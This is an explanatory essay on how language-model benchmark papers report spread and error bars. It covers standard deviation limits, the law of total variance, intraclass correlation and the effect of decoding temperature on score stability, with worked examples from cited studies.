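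That guidance is still in the 2026 checklist. According to the checklist, authors should state the "factors of variability that the error bars are capturing", explain how they calculated the bars, and list their assumptions. They should also say whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. They may print bars of one *sigma*, meaning one standard deviation of whatever quantity the bar describes, as long as they say so.

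Another instruction is to avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values. Bars showing the spread across examples can easily do this. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly has a standard deviation of about 0.22 across questions, so 0.95 ± 0.22 reaches 1.17 on a scale that ends at 1.

The checklist's examples of what might vary are the split between training and test data, the starting values, a randomly drawn parameter and the overall run. These suit experiments that train a model, but they don't include the choice of test questions, which is often the largest source of uncertainty in a language-model benchmark. The split between training and test data is similar.

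NeurIPS rejects papers that omit its checklist, which includes a question about error bars. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, such as the amount of computation required, and a "no" is generally not grounds for rejection.

Answers to the NeurIPS question vary in how much they disclose. *FACE* (2025), a paper on automatic concept extraction, specifies that it reports the mean and standard deviation over five runs with different seeds, marked with "±". *Fractal Graph Contrastive Learning* (2025) answers that its main tables report standard deviations "where repeated runs, folds, or seeds are used", so a reader has to look elsewhere to find out which kind of variation a given table shows. A *fold* is one part of a dataset that researchers have divided so that they can test on each part in turn. Neither paper is a language-model benchmark, but benchmark authors who submit there face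 the same question.

Recht, a computer scientist, thinks the original question was reasonable because it checks whether a result is stable or varies wildly. He objects to the later additions, arguing that nobody has explained how the rules improve the conference's roughly 30,000 submissions, and that the same checklist asks authors to disclose their statistical assumptions but doesn't require them to release their code. He also sees little use for error bars on very small benchmarks such as AIME, which has 15 mathematics problems, because solving even one is interesting and a researcher can read all the answers.

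This argument works well for judging whether a model can solve a problem at all, but less well for comparing models. If one model solves 12 of the 15 problems and another solves 13, reading the answers will show which problems each one solved, but not whether the second model would lead again on new problems.

### How common the practice is

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the best available count in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and a language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected and examined 445 that introduced a new language-model benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

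Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of the 445 papers, or about 71, "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". Elsewhere in the paper, and in a summary on their research group's website, the same figure appears as the share that used statistical testing. The first wording is broader because it includes papers that compared models using confidence intervals but ran no formal test. The share that ran a formal test therefore can't be higher than 16% and is probably lower.

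The review does not report how many of its 445 papers printed a standard deviation, and the 16% figure does not measure this. The reviewers' form asked which statistical methods a paper used to "aggregate and compare the results", with "mean and variance" as a sample answer. In a worked example, Bean and colleagues credit GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with reporting standard deviations over multiple runs. The 16% therefore probably includes some papers that printed standard deviations, but it may leave out papers that printed them and then compared their models by means alone.

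The count also depends on individual judgement, since one main reviewer coded each paper. When second reviewers recoded 46 of the papers, they agreed with the main reviewer on average 68% of the time across 30 questions, and the published agreement figures don't include the question about statistical methods. The sample ends in 2024, the year NeurIPS expanded its guidance, so it can't show whether the longer checklist changed what authors do.

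### What the "±" covers in five papers

| Paper | What varied | Number of units | What the authors concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | the random draws behind the model's words | 5 runs on the same 1,975 sentences | F1 is highly stable |
| Sun and colleagues | the grader's ratings | 20 ratings per translation, according to the caption | the figures give insight into the grader's consistency |
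| Tian and colleagues | which normal scan went with each patient's scan | 5 seeds | presented as a stability analysis |
| *FACE* | the random seed | 5 runs | offered as evidence of statistical significance |
| Leelawat and Griffin | the question | 37 questions | one part of the total uncertainty in the average |

The figure from Wang and colleagues measures how much F1 varies between runs, while Leelawat and Griffin's 0.89 measures how much a model's performance varied across questions. A reader who saw only "83.01 ± 0.15" for Qwen2.5-32B might take 0.15 for the standard error and calculate a 95% interval from 82.7 to 83.3. Redrawing the test cases gives an interval nine times as wide. A caption note such as "standard deviation over five runs on the same reports" would prevent the mistake.

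The appendix by Sun and colleagues leaves readers to work out which spread it reports. The text describes the statistics as based on "all participating samples", which suggests a spread across translations, but the table caption reads "across 20 runs", which suggests a spread across repeated ratings of the same translation.

The numbers in the table support the caption. When Qwen2.5-7B was given no explanation of the idiom, its French-to-English translations had an average rating of about 1.5. The final ratings are whole numbers, so each is at least half a point from 1.5, and their standard deviation can't be much below 0.5. The table's standard deviations for French are around 0.1, too small to be the spread of individual ratings.

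The table lists a variance of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.14 for Hindi-to-English translations by Qwen2.5-14B, although the square root of 0.06 is 0.24. Both figures can be correct if the researchers computed a variance and a standard deviation for each translation's 20 ratings and then averaged each measure over all the translations. For example, if the grader gave each of two-thirds of the translations the same rating all 20 times, and its ratings of each of the others had a standard deviation of 0.43, the average standard deviation would be 0.14 and the average variance 0.06. On that reading, the grader's ratings varied for only a minority of the translations.

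## What does the spread across examples say about a model?

On a right-or-wrong benchmark, every model that answers 90% of the questions correctly has a standard deviation of 0.30 across questions, whichever ones it misses, so the standard deviation adds no information beyond the mean. With finer scoring, the mean limits the standard deviation but doesn't determine it, and the spread is more informative about a model when the mean allows a wider range of standard deviations.

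### How the mean limits the standard deviation

Call the mean of a set of scores m. If every score lies between 0 and 1, the standard deviation can't exceed √(m(1 − m)). The proof takes two lines:

1. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the mean of the squared scores is at most m.
2. The variance equals the mean of the squared scores minus m², so it is at most m − m², which is m(1 − m).

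Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so the standard deviation reaches the limit exactly when every score is 0 or 1, as in right-or-wrong marking. The proof assumes that the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by n. Dividing by n − 1 instead makes it about 0.5% larger for 100 examples.

For scores between 0 and 1, the largest possible standard deviation is 0.50 at a mean of 0.50, and it shrinks towards both ends of the scale. It is 0.46 at a mean of 0.70 and 0.10 at 0.99. If a model improves from 60% to 95% on a right-or-wrong test, its standard deviation falls from 0.49 to 0.22. This drop isn't evidence that the model has become more consistent, because a model that got only 5% right would also have a standard deviation of 0.22.

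On a scale with other end points, the largest possible variance is (highest score − mean) × (mean − lowest score), a result Bhatia and Davis published in 2000. A small set of scores may not be able to reach this limit. Ellis (2025), in *The maximum variance of a finite dataset*, gives the example of five scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.1. The limit is 0.09, but five scores that are all 0 or 1 can't average 0.1. The most spread-out set is 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, with a variance of 0.04. Ellis proved that for n scores between 0 and 1 the shortfall is at most 1/(4n), which is negligible on a benchmark of ordinary size.

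### The intervals in the Llama 3 report

Fractional scores such as ROUGE and F1 usually have a smaller standard deviation than the maximum possible for their mean, so a formula for right-or-wrong scores will usually overstate their uncertainty. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 95% confidence intervals for many benchmarks, calculated as S ± 1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/N), where S is the score and N is the number of examples. This is the usual interval, but with the largest possible standard deviation instead of the measured one.

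For right-or-wrong benchmarks, the two are the same. The Llama 3 team checked the formula with preliminary bootstrap experiments and found it a good approximation "for discrete metrics". But Miller found that the team also used it for fractional scores such as F1, where it tends to make the intervals too wide.

How much too wide the interval is depends on the scores. For the five SQuAD answers in the second section, which have a mean token F1 of 0.68, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.47. The actual one (dividing by n) is 0.37, so the interval is 27% too wide. The error is modest because answers to short factual questions tend to score near 0 or 1. ROUGE scores of long texts cluster in the middle of the range, which makes the error larger. Lin's system R had a mean ROUGE-1 of 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. The formula would give 0.49, making the interval about 3.5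 times as wide as it should be.

The Llama 3 report describes its intervals as a lower bound on the real variation, because they cover only the choice of test examples. That may not hold for fractional scores, since the formula can overstate the variation from that choice. But Miller thinks the report's intervals for reading-comprehension benchmarks are probably too narrow, because the formula ignores the grouping of questions by passage. Accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error in his test on DROP, so the formula would have to overstate the standard deviation threefold to cancel that out.

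### A finding of "reduced stability"

Morsy and Zirikly (2026), in *Beyond Poetry*, tested whether language models can write maqamat, a classical Arabic genre of rhymed prose tales. Five models each wrote five texts for every combination of 14 topics and three kinds of prompt, a total of 210 texts per model. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded every text from 1 ("very far from the spirit of the maqama") to 5.

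In their "Stability Analysis" appendix, Morsy and Zirikly list the mean and standard deviation of each model's overall grades. They conclude that the three *open-weight* models (ALLaM, Qwen and LLaMA), whose parameters anyone can download, show "both lower performance and reduced stability". LLaMA had the lowest mean, 1.05, but also the smallest standard deviation, 0.22, so it would be the most stable of the five models if a small standard deviation indicated stability.

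The mean of a set of whole-number grades puts a lower limit on their standard deviation as well as an upper one. Grades with a mean of 4.17 can't all be equal, and they vary least when 83% are fours and 17% are fives, which gives a standard deviation of √(0.17 × 0.83), or 0.38. In general, if f is the fractional part of the mean, the standard deviation is at least √(f(1 − f)). This is because subtracting the whole-number part of the mean from every grade leaves whole numbers with a mean of f and the same variance. The square of a whole number is never smaller than the number, so the mean of the squares is at least f and the variance is at least f − f².

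| Model | Mean | Lowest possible standard deviation | Reported standard deviation | Highest possible standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.17 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.62 |
| GPT-4o | 2.65 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 1.97 |
| ALLaM | 1.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| Qwen | 1.19 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA | 1.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

The means and standard deviations come from Morsy and Zirikly, and we calculated the limits ourselves. Four of the five models have the smallest standard deviation possible for their mean. GPT-5.4-mini must have received only fours and fives, and the other three only ones and twos, because a single grade outside those pairs would have raised the printed standard deviation by at least 0.01. GPT-4o's standard deviation of 0.53 is what we would expect if about five of its 210 texts got a 1 or a 4 and the rest got a 2 or a 3.

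The calculation depends on the grades being whole numbers, which Morsy and Zirikly don't state outright. Their grading instructions define only five whole-number steps. They also report 15 averages, one for each combination of model and prompt type, each over 70 texts. All 15 match a whole-number total divided by 70, although 30 of every 100 two-decimal averages would not. If the judge had given fractional grades, so many matches would be very unlikely.

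LLaMA's spread is small because about 199 of its 210 texts got a 1, the lowest grade, so the scale can't show how badly they failed. The evidence for GPT-5.4-mini's consistency is that it never scored below 4. Morsy and Zirikly also present its smaller standard deviation than GPT-4o's as a sign of consistent quality, but this adds little, because whole-number grades with GPT-4o's mean of 2.65 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.48.

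The ranking of the models has much better support than the remark about stability. Morsy and Zirikly used paired tests to compare the models' grades on matched texts and corrected for making ten comparisons. A second judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, regraded everything and produced the same order, except that ALLaM and Qwen swapped places. Two Arabic-speaking annotators also preferred GPT-5.4-mini to every other model. One table conflicts with the others by listing overall scores above 4 for GPT-4o, ahead of GPT-5.4-mini. The calculation above uses the other tables, which agree with each other and with the annotators' preferences.

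### Where the spread comes from

When scores can take many values and the mean is well away from both ends of the scale, the standard deviation can be informative. A large one shows that the model did much better on some examples than on others, often because some examples are harder. The wording of the references and chance within a single run also contribute, and only repeated runs can separate chance from difficulty.

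The way a metric works can also widen the spread. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit. It scored each answer against every direct reply that people posted and kept the best match.

| Model | Average answer length (words) | ROUGE-2, mean ± standard deviation (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 6.37 ± 11.39 |
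| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 7.21 ± 11.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 6.16 ± 7.02 |
| Granite3.1-8B | 32.4 | 5.37 ± 5.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 5.72 ± 6.42 |

Qwen and Falcon, the two models with the shortest answers, have by far the largest spreads. The scoring arithmetic probably explains a good part of this. For a 17-word reply, the median length in the study, a single shared word pair gives a 12-word answer about 7 points but a 32-word answer only about 4. Any match therefore moves a short answer's score further from 0. Using the standard deviation as a measure of reliability would penalize both models for being brief.

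A standard deviation is easier to interpret when compared with its upper limit. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions that require combining facts across languages, reports an audit in which a judge scored samples of the benchmark's own text out of 100. In the newer version of the dataset, paragraphs averaged 94.5 with a standard deviation of 7.5, and answers averaged 94.2 with a standard deviation of 19.5. With means this high, the upper limit is about 23 for both.

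The standard deviation for the paragraphs was far below the limit because most had small flaws, and the middle half scored between 94 and 98. The standard deviation for the answers was close to the limit because their scores were nearly all-or-nothing. At least three-quarters of the 460 answers scored 100, and 31 scored below 80. If those 31 averaged about 22 and every other answer scored 100, the mean would be 94.8 and the standard deviation 19.5, almost the published figures. An editor would lightly reread all the paragraphs but look for the 31 bad answers.

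Scores with a middling mean can also fall into two separate clusters. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) is unusual in plotting the score for each input as well as the average. The study trained a small model, GPT-2, to turn structured instructions into sentences. With the standard form of the instructions, the model's outputs averaged 0.68 on a large set of booking dialogues and 0.66 on a small set of health-coaching dialogues, as measured by LaBSE, a metric that compares meanings instead of words. The booking scores formed a single bell-shaped peak, while the coaching scores had something like two peaks. From the averages alone, a reader would conclude that the model handled the two sets about equally well.

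The shape of the distribution also depended on the metric. Most of the same outputs scored near 0 on BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. A cluster of scores or a second peak may come from the model or from the scoring, so it is a reason to read some of the outputs.

### Three models with the same mean and standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation together still leave a great deal open. Suppose three models each summarise the same 100 documents, and all three get a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.30. A *histogram*, which counts how many scores fall in each band, shows how different they are:

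| Score | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.19 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.20 to 0.39 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.40 to 0.59 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 to 0.79 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.80 to 1 | 40 | 50 | 0 |

Model C's scores are scattered across the whole scale. Model D scores 0.30 on half the documents and 0.90 on the other half, so none of its scores are close to its average of 0.60. Model E scores 0.75 on 80 documents and 0 on the other 20, perhaps because it returned nothing for them.

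A paper with many models may not have space for histograms, but it can report a few *quantiles*, which give much of the same information. Quantiles are cut-off points in the sorted list of scores. The *median* has half the scores on each side, and the *lower* and *upper quartiles* mark off the bottom and top quarters.

| | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
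| Median | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Upper quartile | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Share of documents below 0.40 | 30% | 50% | 20% |

The quartiles distinguish model E from models C and D, but they are identical for C and D. Model D's median is 0.60, although none of its summaries received that score. The share of summaries scoring below 0.40 differs between C and D. It is also the most useful number for anyone who needs to know how often a summary will be unusable, provided that the threshold suits the job and the researchers choose it before seeing the results.

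Subgroup averages can show which documents a model scores poorly on, which none of these figures does. Suppose half of the documents are news articles and half are contracts. If model D averages 0.90 on the articles and 0.30 on the contracts, the type of document explains its two clusters, and a newsroom and a law firm should reach opposite conclusions about it. Its overall mean would also depend on the mix of documents. With 80 articles and 20 contracts, the same model would average 0.78. If both types average 0.60, something else explains the clusters, perhaps the length of the documents.

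The maqamat study shows the same thing with real grades. Qwen's standard deviation of 0.39 comes almost entirely from one kind of prompt. The averages for each prompt imply that 40 of its texts scored 2, 36 of them from the plainest prompt, which gave little more than the topic. When the prompt added sample maqamat or a list of stylistic rules, Qwen got a 1 nearly every time.

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) combines subgroup means with a threshold. It tests 13 models on single questions and on longer conversations, and beside each mean it prints the share of scores below zero:

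| Model | Single questions: mean | Below zero | Conversations: mean | Below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-20B | 1.138 | 14.8% | 0.650 | 30.0% |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.463 | 35.5% | 1.310 | 13.0% |

InternLM did much better on single questions and GLM on conversations, and the two models' 95% intervals don't overlap on either test. Averaging the two tests equally would hide this difference, because both models would get 0.89. InternLM's share of negative scores also doubled in conversation, which would matter to someone choosing a model for a chat service.

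### Why "0.12 ± 0.15" misdescribes skewed scores

ROUGE or F1 scores with a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.15 can't follow the bell-shaped curve that many readers assume, because these scores are never negative. In a bell-shaped curve, about two-thirds of the scores would lie within one standard deviation of the mean, here between −0.03 and 0.27, and about one in five would be below zero.

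Ten scores with a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.15 could be four zeros, three scores of 0.10, two of 0.20 and one of 0.50. The standard deviation rounds to 0.15 whether the software divides by n or n − 1. These scores are *skewed*, meaning they stretch much further on one side than on the other. Seven of the ten lie below the mean, and the score of 0.50 supplies over 40% of the total. "Median 0.10, four of ten at zero, best 0.50" would describe them better than the mean and standard deviation, in about the same space.

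Altman (1996), in *Detecting skewness from summary information*, gives medical readers a quick check for skewed data. A bell curve extends more than two standard deviations either side of its mean, so if a measurement can't be negative and its mean is less than twice its standard deviation, the data are probably skewed. Data that pass the check may still not be bell-shaped. Altman's example is measurements of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, in smokers' urine. The original paper gave only means and standard errors, and the skew became visible when Altman converted the standard errors into standard deviations. Benchmark papers can hide skew in the same way. With 100 examples, a standard deviation of 0.15 becomes a standard error of 0.015, so a researcher could report 0.12 ± 0.15 as 0.12 ± 0.015, and the skew would not be apparent.

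Qwen's ROUGE-2 result in the Reddit study, 6.37 ± 11.39, fails Altman's check by a wide margin, since the mean is little more than half the standard deviation. Scores also have a maximum, so the same check can be applied to the distance between the mean and the maximum. The XHotpotQA answers averaged 5.8 points below the maximum with a standard deviation of 19.5, so some scored far below the mean.

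*When means and standard deviations are an incomplete summary* (Koutoumanou, 2026) often prefers the median and interquartile range for data that don't follow a bell curve. On benchmarks, the median is more useful alongside the mean than as a replacement for it. *SWE-Prometheus* (2026), which measures how much models improve the engineering practices of real software projects, treats a mean well above the median as a sign that a few unusually large improvements are raising the mean. It keeps the mean as its main figure because the median ignores the size of those improvements. Because its public comparison has only 22 tasks, it also reports the result for each one.

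The median can also hide failures. In both versions of XHotpotQA, the median and both quartiles of the answer scores were 100, and the share of answers below 80 rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%. But the standard deviation rose from 14.5 to 19.5 while the mean fell by 1.3 points, which suggests that the bad answers in the newer sample scored lower. Reporting the average score of the answers below 80 would have shown this directly.

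## Does a large spread across examples mean that the model is unstable?

No, a model can give exactly the same answers every time and still have a large spread across examples, because some examples are harder for it than others. The result on any one example may also depend partly on chance, which contributes to the spread.

Two models, C and D (not the summarisers in the previous section), take a test of 100 right-or-wrong questions. Model C always gets the same 50 questions right and the other 50 wrong. Model D has a 50% chance of getting each question right. In a single run, model C's mean is 0.50 and its standard deviation is 0.50. Model D usually gets between 45 and 55 questions right, and its standard deviation also rounds to 0.50 anywhere in that range.

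On a second run, model C gets the same result on all 100 questions, while model D's result changes on about 50. A user who can check answers and try each question twice would get correct answers to about 75 questions from model D, but still only 50 from model C.

Model C is perfectly stable, although it is wrong half the time. Real models can show a milder version of this pattern. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded benchmark questions and found that less capable models tended to be more consistent, though often wrong.

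Conversely, a model can have no spread across examples even though its text changes on every run. Suppose each of its summaries has six words and shares five with a six-word reference, so that every ROUGE-1 score is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0. If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat", the model could write "the cat lay on the mat" in one run and "the dog sat on the mat" in the next. Both score 0.83, although the second has the wrong animal. Because the text can change while the score stays the same, *Are LLMs reliable?* (2025), a study of clinical notes, separately measured how often repeated notes were identical and how close they were in meaning.

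### Splitting the variance in two

Every example has an *expected score*, the average the model would get on it over a great many runs. For a right-or-wrong question, this is the model's chance of answering correctly. The *law of total variance* states that the variance of the scores equals the variance of the examples' expected scores plus the average variance within an example. In symbols:

Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σ²]

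Here s is a score, x is an example's expected score, σ² is the variance of that example's scores over repeated runs, and E is the average over examples.

This follows from splitting the difference between a score and the overall mean into two parts, the score minus the example's expected score and that expected score minus the overall mean. Squaring their sum gives the two squared differences plus twice their product. For any one example, the second difference is fixed and the first averages to zero over many runs, so the product also averages to zero, leaving only the two squared differences.

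For right-or-wrong questions, the variance within an example is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer. For model C, p is always 0 or 1, so nothing varies within an example. For model D, p is always 1/2, so all the variance is within examples.

Miller considers a case between these two, in which p, the chance of a right answer, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across examples. The average of p is then 1/2 and the average of p² is 1/3. The variance between examples is 1/3 − (1/2)², or 1/12, and the average variance within an example is 1/2 − 1/3, or 1/6.

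| Model | Variance between examples | Average variance within an example | Total | Share within examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Miller's case | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| D | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

All three models have a standard deviation of 0.50. A paper that printed 0.50 ± 0.50 could be describing any of them.

Some papers report the within-example spread instead. *Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for Technical Telecom Question Answering* (2025), for example, gives the standard deviation of ROUGE-L over 20 answers to the same question, which measures the model's stability.

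### Why one run is not enough

In a single run, each right-or-wrong question is scored 0 or 1. The probability that a randomly chosen question scores 1 is the model's average chance of answering correctly, so the distribution of single results depends only on that average. *Strong identifiability and parameter learning in regression with heterogeneous response* (2022) illustrates this with two equal groups. Raising the chance in one group and lowering it by the same amount in the other leaves the distribution unchanged. A model with a 0.9 chance on half the questions and 0.1 on the rest would produce the same kind of data as one with chances of 0.6 and 0.4. More questions would make the estimate of the mean more precise but would not distinguish the two models.

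A second run gives a pair of results for each question, and the pairs differ between models. Out of 100 questions, the expected counts are:

| Model | Right twice | Wrong twice | Right once |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Miller's case | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| D | 25 | 25 | 50 |

If a model has chance p of answering a question correctly, it gets exactly one of two attempts right with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance within that example, p(1 − p). The average variance within examples is therefore half the share of questions that the model gets right exactly once. For model D, that share is 50%, so the variance within examples is 0.25, which is the whole variance. In Miller's case, the share is 33%, so the variance within examples is 0.167. The total is again 0.25, so the variance between examples is 0.083 (1/12).

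*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) applies the same reasoning to coins that may be biased. If someone flips many coins twice each, and a quarter land heads twice, a quarter tails twice, and a quarter in each mixed order, then nearly all the coins must be fair. The flips describe the whole collection even though two are far too few to judge any single coin. The paper also notes that t flips per coin carry information only about the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ, where p is a coin's probability of heads. In a benchmark, p is the model's probability of answering an example correctly, so one run gives only the average of p. Estimating the variance between examples also requires the average of p², which takes a second run.

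Fractional scores such as ROUGE have the same problem. One run gives the spread of scores across documents, but it doesn't show whether a summary that scored 0.20 was a typical result on a hard document or an unusually low one on an easy document.

On a multiple-choice test, a researcher can read p directly, without a second run, if the model answers with a single *token* (a word or part of a word) and the software reports the probability of each possible token. Miller recommends this method where possible. It does not work when the model has to reason in writing before it answers.

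The same law can separate the effect of prompt wording from the difficulty of the question. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested models on benchmark questions altered with typos, extra spaces or paraphrases that left the correct answer unchanged. They found that these changes could account for up to half of a model's variance. But they ran each version only once, so a wrong answer after a typo might be due to the typo or to chance, and they therefore treat their figure as an upper limit on the effect of the changes.

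### Real models between C and D

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the variance that lies between examples:

ICC = variance between examples / (variance between examples + average variance within an example)

It is 1 for model C, 1/3 for Miller's case and 0 for model D.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the ICC for 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. Each model attempted every problem five times, and LeetCode's judge accepted or rejected each program. The ICC ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so these models were closer to C than to D.

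| Model | Mean | Standard deviation across problems | Average variance within a problem | ICC | Results that change between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.3% | 0.50 | 0.042 | 0.83 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.1% | 0.50 | 0.087 | 0.65 | 17.4% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.48 | 0.011 | 0.95 | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.39 | 0.064 | 0.59 | 12.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 0.34 | 0.039 | 0.66 | 7.9% |

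The standard deviations and the last column are calculated from Zhou and colleagues' variance figures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have nearly the same mean and the same standard deviation, but Gemini's results change about twice as often between attempts. Sonnet solved 43 problems on all five attempts and Gemini solved 36, although Gemini's mean was slightly higher.

A model can have a larger spread across examples than another model and still be more stable. Qwen-Turbo has a larger standard deviation than Gemini 3 Flash, but its results change about one-sixth as often. Across all 16 models, the correlation between the total variance and the variance within problems is about 0.1, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

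The ICC is a better guide to stability than the standard deviation, but it depends on how much the examples differ as well as on how much the model's results change, because it is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between examples. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) explain in *The reliability paradox* that if two psychological tests have the same measurement error, the one whose participants are more alike will have the lower ICC. In the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro's results change slightly less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but its ICC is 0.66 against 0.83. Gemini 3.1 Pro passes most of the problems, so there is less variance between problems, and a similar amount of random change makes up a larger share of the total.

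A model can also have a high ICC when its marks often change slightly between runs. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) reports a test in which models marked each of 291 exam criteria five times. InternVL3 had an ICC of 0.874 but an exact repeatability of only 49.8%. Its marks varied by about a quarter of a mark on average, which is small compared with the differences between criteria. Pixtral had a higher ICC than Qwen2.5-VL (0.862 against 0.790) but lower exact repeatability (36.4% against 41.9%). It therefore helps to report the size of the changes along with the ICC, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) do for an automated grader of health advice.

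### What happens at temperature zero

*Temperature* controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Several studies above used greedy decoding, which is a temperature of zero. Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more repeatable, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the spread across examples.

Miller shows that lowering the temperature to zero may not shrink the standard deviation across examples. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with one token, and at temperature 1 its chances of being right range evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance above 1/2 becomes 1 and every chance below 1/2 becomes 0, as in model C. The variance within examples falls from 1/6 to 0, while the variance between examples rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance stays at 1/4 and the standard deviation at 0.50,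 even though a rerun changes a third of the results at temperature 1 and none at temperature zero.

Switching to temperature zero also makes the mean harder to estimate. At temperature 1, a researcher can average many attempts at each question to remove almost all of the within-example variance, so that mainly the between-example variance of 1/12 contributes to the standard error. At temperature zero, repeated attempts are identical, so averaging them leaves the full variance of 1/4.

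Lowering the temperature can also shift the mean. In Miller's second example, the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, with an average of 0.67. At temperature zero, three-quarters of them round up to 1, so the mean rises to 0.75 and the variance between examples increases about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance.

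Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar trade-off in the differences between pairs of models' scores on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the variance in those differences came from variation between attempts at the same question. At 0.2, most came from variation between questions, but the total was about the same. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and caution that their figures apply only to that setting. The variance within problems would probably be larger at a higher temperature.

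### When a larger spread can be a hint

When scores are fractional, there is a reasonable argument that a large spread is some evidence of instability. Suppose two models summarise the same 1,000 documents. Both have a mean of 0.50, but their standard deviations are 0.15 and 0.25, so their variances are 0.0225 and 0.0625. If differences between documents contribute 0.02 to each variance, the variance within a document is 0.0025 for the first model and 0.0425 for the second. Over repeated runs, the first model's score on the same document would typically vary by about 0.05 and the second's by about 0.21. This argument doesn't apply to right-or-wrong tests, because the mean determines the standard deviation.

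The argument depends on the assumption that differences between documents contribute equally to both models' variance. Wang found that models with similar overall accuracy also do similarly on individual questions, which offers some support for this assumption. But two models can agree about which documents are hard and still differ in how much the difficulty affects them. If the first model's expected scores range from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second's from 0.2 to 0.8, with the documents in the same order, the second has nine times as much variance between documents. The second model could therefore have the larger spread even if its score on each document never changed between runs.

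The scoring must also treat both models alike. ROUGE-2 did not do so in the Reddit study, where it probably widened the spread of the models with the shortest answers. A researcher could test whether the variance between documents is equal by rerunning both models on a sample of documents, but those reruns would measure stability directly, so the researcher would no longer need the spread as a hint.

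A small spread is stronger evidence about run-to-run stability than a large one, because the variance within examples can't exceed the total variance. If GPT-4o's standard deviation of 0.012 on the hospital notes is right, its ROUGE-1 score on the same note would typically vary by no more than about 0.012 between runs. Gemma's standard deviation is 0.173, so its run-to-run spread could be anywhere from 0 to 0.173. These limits apply only to chance variation that is independent from one note to the next. If the provider changed the model between runs, every score could shift together.

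Some users also call a model "unreliable" if there is a real chance that it will summarise their one new document very badly, whatever the cause. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) argues that low scores deserve particular attention when they measure something like safety, and it compares models by the low end of their score distributions as well as by their averages. A large spread can be a warning of very bad summaries. If a summary is poor by chance, running the model again may produce a better one, but a document that the model always summarises badly needs a different model or a person.

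## How is a model's stability measured?

The basic method is to run every example several times under the same conditions and see how much its score changes. For each example, the researcher calculates the standard deviation of its scores over the runs, then averages these standard deviations over all the examples. Suppose a model summarises three documents four times and gets these ROUGE-1 scores:

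| Document | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Standard deviation within the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.038 |

The 0.038 in the corner is the typical run-to-run spread for one document. Papers more often report either the standard deviation across examples, which is 0.25 for the three scores in run 1, or the standard deviation of the run averages, which is 0.024 for the four in the bottom row.

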